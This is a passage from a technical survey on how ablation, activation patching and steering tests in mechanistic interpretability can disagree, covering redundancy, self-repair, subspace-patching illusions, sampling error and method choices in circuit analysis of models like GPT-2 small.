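$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i,$$

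where $v_i$ is the direction that component $i$ writes, $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly it writes on that prompt, and $F_0$ is everything else. Khemais calls each pair of $v_i$ and $\alpha_i$ a carrier. A linear function $\psi$ and a constant $b$ turn the state into a score, $s(x) = \psi(F(x)) + b$, whose sign is the model's decision. In the running example, the score could be the logit difference between Mary and John. Each unit of $\alpha_i$ adds $\beta_i = \psi(v_i)$ to it.

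Now take a donor prompt $x_A$ with a positive score and a receiver prompt $x_B$ with a negative one. Patching replaces $\alpha_i(x_B)$ with $\alpha_i(x_A)$, while ablation deletes the term. (Khemais deletes it by editing the model's weights, but proves that for a single component this gives the same result as overwriting its activation.) The receiver's score changes by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)], \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

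The decision flips if the change is larger than the receiver's distance from zero. The patching effect therefore depends on how much the component's activity differs between the two prompts, while the ablation effect depends on its activity on one of them. A component that writes equally strongly on both prompts has no patching effect but may have a large ablation effect. One that is inactive on the receiver can have a large patching effect and no ablation effect.

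To show that the gap can change verdicts, Khemais constructs a case with two or more identical carriers. Each has $\beta = 1$, writes at strength 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and the constant $b$ puts the receiver's score at −1. With three carriers, $b$ is 0.5 and the scores are:

| Run | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Donor, unchanged | 3.5 | Positive |
| Receiver, unchanged | −1.0 | Negative |
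| Receiver, any one carrier patched | 0.5 | Flips |
| Receiver, any one carrier ablated | −0.5 | Unchanged |
| Donor, any one carrier ablated | 2.5 | Unchanged |

Every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does. There is no sampling error anywhere in the example.

Khemais attributes the result to redundancy, which is only partly right. With a single carrier and the same settings, patching still flips the receiver and ablation still doesn't. But ablation would flip the donor, from 0.5 to −0.5, so an experimenter who ablated on both prompts would notice the carrier. With duplicates, ablation misses the carrier on both prompts.

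Some of the disagreement also comes from counting flipped decisions instead of measuring changes in the score. Patching one carrier from donor to receiver raises the receiver's score by 1.5, and patching it from receiver to donor lowers the donor's score by 1.5. Only the first patch flips the decision, because the receiver's score starts 1 below zero and the donor's starts 3.5 above it. Each patch changes the score by the same amount, a third of the gap between donor and receiver. Patching and ablation would still disagree if the experimenter recorded scores, because ablating the same carrier moves the receiver's score by only 0.5.

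The same arithmetic extends to the other tests. Each of them gives the carrier a new strength on the receiver, and they differ in the value they choose:

| Test | New strength | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$ |
| Mean ablation | The average, $\bar\alpha_i$ | $\beta_i\,[\bar\alpha_i - \alpha_i(x_B)]$ |
| Patching | $\alpha_i(x_A)$ | $\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)]$ |
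| Steering by an amount $c$ along $v_i$ | $\alpha_i(x_B) + c$ | $\beta_i\, c$ |

The change from steering does not depend on $\alpha_i$. In this model, steering measures how the score responds to a direction, but not whether the network ever writes to that direction.

Khemais reports a milder version of the disagreement in a trained network. Small four-layer transformers learned to look up a value from a list, given either the key or a coded version of it. In one, patching the first-layer MLP between the two formats closed a median of 104% of the gap and flipped the answer 85% of the time. Editing the weights to remove the same signal left 57% of answers correct in the receiver's format. Many pass rules would still accept this as a large ablation effect. The edit also removed only the main directions in which the component's activity differed between formats, so some of the signal may have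 survived. Khemais treats a recovery above 100% as a mark of redundancy, but in the construction each patch closes only $1/n$ of the gap when there are $n$ carriers. In an additive model, recovery can exceed 100% only if another part of the network has the opposite effect.

The theorem assumes that the decision is a linear function of the state and that deleting one term leaves the others unchanged. Real transformers meet these assumptions only approximately. Ablating a head breaks the second assumption, because the MLP in the same layer takes the head's output as input. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablations across five small networks and found that the additive model predicted the ablated network less well where the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cut-off that had separated good predictions from bad in the original 14 ablations failed on the full set of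 39.

The effect of ablating a component can depend heavily on which other components are intact. In one network, ablating a single head made the network misread one format 93% of the time. When that head and the MLP in its layer were ablated together, the network read the same format correctly 99.7% of the time but misread the other format 97.7% of the time. The head was necessary for the first format only while the MLP was intact.

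### When the model compensates for an ablation

After an ablation, later components can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets the later layers recompute.

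For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

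McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme case with a toy function. A component outputs $x = u$, and the final output is $y = x + f$. The backup term $f$ is 0 as long as $x$ equals $u$, and becomes $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y = u$, so the component's total effect is zero, although its direct effect is $u$. Unlike in the OR circuit, the backup is idle until the component is ablated, so ablating only the backup also has no effect on the output.

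Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

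Part of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

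where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the stream shrinks by 2%. The logit then gains 0.30 from rescaling and loses 0.51 from the missing head, for a net drop of only 0.21. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. For one head they examined, it amplified the remaining logits on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, and on all of them under zero ablation. Freezing the factor during the ablation prevents this.

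Incomplete repair can cause both kinds of failure. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the model restores 70% of it, which leaves an ablation effect of 0.30. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a test against zero needs 155 prompts for a power of 0.80, compared with 14 without repair. The experimenter can avoid missing the effect by using more prompts. But if passing requires a drop of at least 0.36, the head fails regardless of the number of prompts, although it would pass easily without repair.

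Rushing and Nanda argue that this should seldom mislead a search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and even a large fractional loss rarely changes which ones look important. They concede that borderline components may be misclassified, and that repair may be complete on narrow sets of prompts. McGrath and colleagues are more pessimistic, suggesting that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal. Which view applies depends on how complete the repair is for the behaviour being studied, which an average over general text cannot show.

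A related mechanism may weaken steering. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even in ordinary runs. This happened in five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly.

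Patrawala and colleagues also measured which directions the next layer reverses. If that layer responds to a small push $\Delta$ with $\lambda\Delta$, the net push is $(1 + \lambda)\Delta$. Where the correction was active, many of the previous layer's main directions had $\lambda$ near −1, so the next layer would cancel the push almost entirely. Others had $\lambda$ near 0.5, which would amplify the push by half. They suggest that steering may have to be strong enough to overcome the correction, and note that earlier work needed up to ten times a feature's highest observed activation. They did not test this explanation with steering experiments. If it is right, a weak push can fail on a direction that the model uses, and the experimenter would need a stronger push, not more prompts.

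### Routes the model does not normally use

Redundancy and self-repair make tests miss components that matter, but tests can also succeed on directions that play no part in the model's ordinary computation. The clearest case is steering after the last layer. Apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference between Mary and John corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction after the last layer bypasses the heads that normally find the right name, and it raises that difference in any transformer, however the model chooses between the names.

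Steering at an earlier layer is more informative, because the remaining layers have to turn the steered activation into an answer. Steering still replaces the computation that would normally produce the signal. If steering succeeds, the later layers can use the direction, but the earlier layers may never write to it. If they don't, ablation will have nothing to remove and patching will have no difference to copy, so neither test will find an effect.

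Patching can go wrong in a less obvious way when the experimenter patches a chosen direction or subspace, and not a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the patch can make the output change as if a feature had changed, while working through a dormant pathway. An activation with three coordinates is enough to illustrate this. Let $x$ be 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, with

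$$h = (x,\; x,\; 0), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_3.$$

The model uses $h_1$. The second coordinate, $h_2$, also tracks $x$ but does not affect the output. The third, $h_3$, could affect the output but is always zero. Patching the direction halfway between $h_2$ and $h_3$, which is $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the clean run into the corrupted one changes the activation from $(-1, -1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0, 1)$. The output changes from −1 to 1, its clean value, because the two runs differ in $h_2$ and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in $h_3$.

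Ablation and steering do not expose the problem. Removing the same direction from the clean activation gives $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$ and an output of 0, so the direction appears necessary. Steering along it also changes the output. Khemais likewise describes the illusion as surviving the usual checks of necessity and sufficiency. A rule that requires every test to pass can therefore accept a direction that the model does not use, even without noise.

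Patching the coordinates separately does expose it. Patching $h_2$ alone changes nothing because the output ignores it, and patching $h_3$ alone changes nothing because it is zero in both runs. Another warning sign is that the original patch sets $h_3$ to 1, a value it never takes in an ordinary run.

A direction should not be rejected just because it contains a part the output ignores. The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also contains such a part, yet patching it works through $h_1$, the coordinate that the model uses. The test should be whether the part that affects the output normally varies with the feature. Makelov and colleagues conclude that a claim about a subspace needs additional evidence, not that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability. Their example involves freely chosen directions, whereas patching an entire head copies only values that the head actually produced,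 so it cannot create this particular mixture within the head's output.

### What each result supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims often go beyond their evidence. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. For example, if changing some activations induces refusal, a researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are the model's refusal mechanism, because other mechanisms could produce the same result.

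Changing a behaviour through a component does not show that the component is necessary. An experiment that adds activity doesn't test what happens without the component. Ablation does test this, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it shows only the effect of the chosen ablation, not that the behaviour has a unique location.

They also describe counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for simple claims about components. As McGrath and colleagues note, researchers know every parameter of the network and can intervene as often as they like, so they can rerun the same prompt with a head replaced and see what would have happened. But rerunning the prompt cannot establish which replacement value corresponds to the head's "absence", or whether the head is the right unit to replace.

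Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which hypotheses the evidence cannot tell apart. For the idealised cases in this section, with unlimited prompts, the expected results are:

| Role in the model | Ablation | Patching, clean into corrupted | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only route to the behaviour | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One of two duplicates (OR) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Main component with a complete backup | Fails | Passes | Passes |
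| One of two parts that must work together (AND) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Idle backup | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Direction that later layers respond to but the model never writes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Direction mixing an ignored signal with a dormant pathway | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The pattern of passes and failures is more informative than a single test result. A component that fails only ablation probably has a substitute, and one that passes only ablation probably needs another component to produce the behaviour. Some roles still produce identical patterns. For instance, the tests cannot distinguish a duplicate from a component with a backup unless the experimenter also checks whether other components change after the ablation.

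### The class of components that passes every test

The table suggests that requiring a component to pass every test selects only components that have no substitute and can control the behaviour on their own. This excludes some components that are causally responsible for the behaviour. In the OR circuit, A and B both drive the output, but neither passes every test, because each can substitute for the other. In the AND circuit, A and B have no substitutes, but they still fail because neither can restore the behaviour alone.

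That inference needs two qualifications. Real substitutes are often incomplete, so ablating a duplicated component may still have some effect, and the component may pass if the threshold is low enough. How strongly the rule favours components without substitutes therefore depends on the threshold. For directions, the selected class is not strictly narrower, because the mixed direction passes every test without being responsible for anything in an ordinary run.

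Whether a structural failure is a false negative depends on the claim under test. Rejecting A in the OR circuit is an error if the claim is that A takes part in the behaviour, but correct if the claim is that the behaviour depends on A, because the model still produces the behaviour without A. McGrath and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate for its loss. They suggest that formal work on "actual causality", which deals with what caused a particular outcome, may help, but they do not settle the question.

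Sometimes a researcher wants the narrower claim. Someone who plans to remove a behaviour by deleting one head needs to know that no backup will restore it, and if the ablation test fails, the plan will not work. Someone looking for a single direction that can turn a behaviour both on and off needs both ablation and steering to succeed. The rule can serve these purposes even though it rejects components that contribute jointly or redundantly, but an explanation of how the model produces the behaviour would be incomplete without those components.

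## How much a single test's verdict varies with prompts, controls and method

A single test can give different verdicts on the same claim about the same component of the same model, for three main reasons. First, the prompts are only a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different average. Second, the experimenter has to choose a metric, a replacement value and a place to intervene, and different choices measure different quantities. Third, experimenters often pick the components that scored best and then test them on the same prompts, which exaggerates their effects. Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the differences between methods and only partly corrects for selection.

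### Sampling error near the threshold

Suppose ablating a head really lowers the logit difference by 0.40, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts as before, and the threshold is 0.36. The head should pass, but the margin is small:

| Prompts | Chance that the head passes | Chance that two experimenters with separate samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
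| 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.008 |

Sampling error matters most close to the threshold, which is a drop of 0.36. A head whose true drop is exactly 0.36 passes half the time with any number of prompts. A head with a true drop of 0.60 passes about 95% of the time with 100 prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much effects vary between prompts. They patched the edges (connections between components) in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and on "Greater-Than", in which the model completes a year later than one in the prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean effect. It often exceeded the mean when they used edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation that researchers often use instead of exact patching.

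This variation is modest for a test of one edge against zero, although Méloux and colleagues describe it as a fundamental instability. By the power formula used earlier, such a test needs about 2 prompts to reach a power of 0.80 if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 7 if it equals the mean, compared with 155 for the head in the earlier example. The variation matters more when a procedure has to pick a circuit from the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, because small errors can move edges across the cut-off.

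Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap to measure how much the circuit found depends on the sample of prompts. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average over eight combinations of model and task was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their edges. Scores ranged from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on a task about matching verbs to their subjects. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations reaches it.

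Fresh datasets from the same source gave a higher average overlap (0.790) than the bootstrap did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate fresh samples of the same size. The paper suggests that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John task disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with fresh datasets. Such a large gap suggests that the experiments differed in more than how they drew the prompts, so the two overlap scores may not be comparable.

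### Choosing and testing heads on the same prompts

A search usually starts by ranking all the candidates on one test and keeping the best. The measured effects of the ones kept will tend to be too large, because a candidate is more likely to rank near the top if error inflated its result. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any effect, and the experimenter ablates each of them on 100 prompts. If the errors are independent, the top head will appear to lower the logit difference by 0.39 on average, which exceeds the threshold of 0.36. Its expected measured effect on new prompts would be zero.

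Heads with real effects also look stronger than they are when they pass the threshold. A head with a true drop of 0.30 passes about a third of the time, and when it does, its measured drop averages 0.46. If the experimenter retests it on 100 new prompts, it again has only about a one-in-three chance of passing.

With 1,000 prompts, the largest apparent drop among 144 irrelevant heads would be only 0.12, well below the threshold. But if a head passes when its drop differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, about seven irrelevant heads still pass, as in the earlier search, regardless of the number of prompts.

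Requiring a component to pass all three tests is also a weaker check when one of those tests was used to select it. If an experimenter picks an attention head for its high ablation score and then counts the same score as a passed ablation test, only patching and steering provide new evidence.

The remedy is to select components on one set of prompts and test them on another. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to find the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that best separated the two. They then zeroed those coordinates and tested the model on another 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed a random 1%.

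The sets selected separately on the two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. However, phenomena with higher overlap did not have significantly larger ablation effects. A selection that repeats reliably on new data therefore does not necessarily pick out strong causes.

### Comparing the chosen heads with random ones

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, combined separate selection and test sets with matched controls. GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated list. Given four words, a full stop and the first three words again, it should produce the fourth. Huang measured the log-probability of the correct word in nats (natural-log units), zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 examples, kept the five whose ablation lowered this value most, and tested those five on another 100.

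On the new examples, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. No control set had as large an effect as the chosen heads, so the p-value was 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws can give. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the data also agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.974), so neither sampling error nor selection explains the result. But Huang tried only one way of dividing the data.

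It is much less certain whether the heads matter specifically for copying. Huang ablated the same heads while the model did simple addition, and subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the damage to addition was about two thirds as large as the damage to copying. Among random sets of heads, 7.8% had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to running a larger version once, with 500 examples per task, and reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads would have passed only the first run with a cut-off of 0.10, and neither run with the usual 0.05.

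The p-value in this test gives the position of the chosen heads among random sets of heads, which themselves differ in how specific their effects are. Adding prompts makes the estimate of that position more precise but, unlike in the power calculations, does not push the p-value towards zero, even if the true difference is positive. The larger run therefore suggests that the chosen heads are not unusually specific, although their effect on copying again exceeded both sets of controls. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the difference was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it.

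### Ablating a head or a mixture of heads

An attention layer computes a separate output for each head. A matrix called the output projection then combines these outputs into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. To ablate one head, the experimenter has to overwrite its output before the projection. Overwriting a slice of the layer's final output is just as easy to program, but it removes parts of every head's contribution.

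Ablating before a layer's projection can give a different result from ablating after it. Suppose a layer has two heads, head 1 outputs 3, head 2 outputs 1, and the projection produces their sum and their difference, $(4, 2)$. Removing head 1 before the projection gives $(1, -1)$. Zeroing the first coordinate after the projection gives $(0, 2)$, which keeps head 1's contribution to the second coordinate and removes head 2's contribution to the first.

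Huang found this error in existing software and compared that software with the correct version on the copying task. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057). Their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap, as would usually happen with two unrelated rankings. The effects differed by 0.067 nats per head on average, which is about a sixth of the 0.412 nats of the chosen heads, although Huang calls the two comparable. The difference is still more than twice the effect of an average random head, so it is large enough to change the order of most heads.

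The faulty version still changes the model's output, so the results don't reveal the mistake, and adding prompts only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. Huang's code therefore checks before each experiment that the intervention changes only the intended head's slice of the projection's input.

It is unclear how many published results have this problem. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) both correctly intervene on the input to the projection. Intervening after the projection is also valid if the claim is about a coordinate of the layer's output rather than a head.

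### Metrics that cannot move

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the addition examples. Accuracy is a poor metric for both tasks. On addition, no ablation can lower accuracy below zero, so a test that requires a drop in accuracy has zero power no matter how many prompts it uses.

On copying, accuracy changes only if another word becomes more likely than the right one. The right word's log-probability averaged −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of Huang's chosen heads would reduce this to about 29%, and the right word could still be the most likely. A head could therefore fail a threshold on accuracy but easily pass one on log-probability.

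Zero accuracy before ablation can also make a head look specific to one task when it isn't. Here, accuracy on addition was already zero, so ablating a head could lower accuracy only on copying. But ablating the chosen heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum from its average of −7.44 nats, so by that measure it damaged addition too.

### Which value replaces the head's output

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why different kinds of ablation give different results for the same component. Replacing a component's output deletes the information it carried, but the new value can also give the rest of the model misleading information, an effect they call spoofing. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and one component carries the information about which is right. If the replacement only deletes that information, the model should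 give each answer a probability of 50%. If the replacement comes from a prompt whose correct answer is the other one, the model gives the wrong answer a high probability. The second replacement has a much larger effect, although the component carried the same information in both cases.

To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

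$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_A(X, a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. The effect of setting $A$ to the least damaging constant can't exceed that of zero, mean or resample ablation, provided the resampled prompt is independent of the original, because zero and the mean are constants and resampling averages over many constants.

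Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task, using the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with a reference ranking, which they obtained by replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different, unrelated names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

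With a fixed threshold, the choice of replacement can therefore determine the verdict. A typical component with an effect of 0.050 on this measure under zero ablation has an effect of about 0.006 under optimal ablation. It would pass a threshold of 0.010 under zero ablation and fail it under optimal ablation, and the verdicts would still differ however much data was collected. The smaller number isn't necessarily right, since an optimised constant may, as Li and Janson concede, bring into use mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

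In a small 2026 replication on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the choice of ablation method changed the direction of a head's effect as well as its size. The replication measured a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to repeated sequences. Zeroing the head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its average raised it by 7%. The study covered only one layer of one model, did not try resample ablation, and took its effect sizes from a single run.

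The head may not drive the feature, and zeroing it may merely have disrupted the model. Alternatively, mean ablation may have preserved the head's signal that something was repeated, because the average came from the same prompts, all of which contained a repetition. The same problem can arise in the Mary-and-John task. Averaging over prompts without repetitions would help to separate these explanations.

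The type of ablation sometimes matters less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads of Llama-3.1-8B for mathematical word problems and ablated them. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with 6.0% when five random heads were zero-ablated. Zero and mean ablation would therefore give the same verdict on the selected heads at any reasonable threshold.

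Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a likely reason why some models are more sensitive than others to the choice between zero and mean ablation. In five of their seven models, the average activations were close to zero, so the two methods substituted nearly the same values, and the resulting drops correlated at 0.988 or higher across phenomena. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, whose average activations were often far from zero. Much of the work on ablation, including Huang's experiments and Li and Janson's comparison, uses smaller versions of GPT-2, so it may overstate the problem for other models.

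The choice of replacement value also affects the controls. Averaged over all seven models, ablating the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by 7.61 points with zeros and 7.88 with averages. Ablating random coordinates lowered it by 1.68 points with zeros and 5.82 with averages. The margin over the control therefore shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06, so the verdict could change under a pass rule based on that margin, even though the raw effect hardly changed.

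Huang's comparison with random heads does not remove this uncertainty, because Huang used only zero ablation. Zeroing heads that supply a constant offset could do more damage than zeroing random heads, even if the offset heads carry no information about the list being copied.

### Varying several choices at once

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, changing how the search combined scores across prompts and which replacement values it used turned a 28-edge circuit into a 10-edge one, with only 3 edges in common. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure doesn't favour either. On the Mary-and-John task, two settings produced circuits that shared only one edge, but both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so the difference between them matters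 less.

The disagreement is limited to a small share of edges. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Four of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and whether the other 460 appeared depended more on the settings.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) systematically tested combinations of seven analysis choices to find out whether two competent analysts could file the same explanation of a model under the EU's AI Act. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again the Mary-and-John one. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread, such as "early layers, distributed".

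Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Mahale then calculated how often they would differ if all analysts agreed on one of the choices:

| Choice that all analysts share | Statements that still differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Behaviour metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
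| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric reduces disagreement the most, but most of it remains. The last row shows that using the same prompts helps little when the analysts differ on everything else. This doesn't mean sampling error is negligible, because two analysts who differed only in their prompts could still disagree, and the table doesn't show how often.

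Much of the 73.2% comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. The two most common statements were "early layers, distributed" (41.1% of the total) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale treats these as contradictory, but they need not conflict when they describe circuits of different sizes. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which the counts imply was "early layers, distributed".

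When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about whether the behaviour arises early, midway or late in the model, compared with 38% of pairs of random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore do find something about the model, but on this task, the answer to even this simple question can change when the search uses different defensible settings.

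## Test batteries on circuits built by hand and circuits found in trained models

The true circuit of a trained model is unknown, so when two searches return different circuits for the same model, nobody can tell which one missed a real cause. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether a battery of tests has given the right answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that researchers validating a protocol for checking circuits must see whether it separates true circuits from false ones, which requires models whose circuits they already know. Such models exist, but most work on testing circuits uses circuits found in ordinary trained models.

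### Three criteria for the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task and judged it by three criteria. All three use $F(C)$, the average logit difference when the experimenter mean-ablates every head outside the circuit $C$. For the full model $M$, $F(M)$ is 3.56.

Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

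A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, form an OR structure, $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion deals with this case by removing the same set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the model. The gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$ within the circuit. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and $K$ is all of it, the circuit has nothing left while the model still has $C_2$, so the gap is large.

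A circuit of 26 heads has over 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which built $K$ step by step to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

Minimality requires every component $v$ to make a difference after the removal of some set $K$:

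$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Removing $K$ first exposes backup heads, which would otherwise look irrelevant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Every component in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56, or about 0.036. This threshold is low, and choosing $K$ separately for each component makes it easier to meet.

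The criteria have no pass thresholds, so it is hard to say how good these numbers are. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with a naive one that lacked the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the fuller circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

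### Tests that start from an ideal circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into significance tests. They treat a circuit $C^*$ as a set of edges and usually remove an edge by patching in its value from a corrupted prompt. They score behaviour on each input with a metric such as the logit difference.

In three "idealised" tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so the circuit passes by default.

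The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on the same input, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit should outperform the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

For the independence test, the experimenter removes the circuit and runs what remains, $\overline{C^*}$. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear relationships. They compare the result with values obtained by shuffling the model's scores among the inputs.

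The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Removing an edge $e$ changes the circuit's score by an average absolute amount $\delta(e, C^*)$. To find out what an irrelevant edge would do, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges, $e^I$, from this enlarged circuit $C^I$. The null hypothesis for each original edge is

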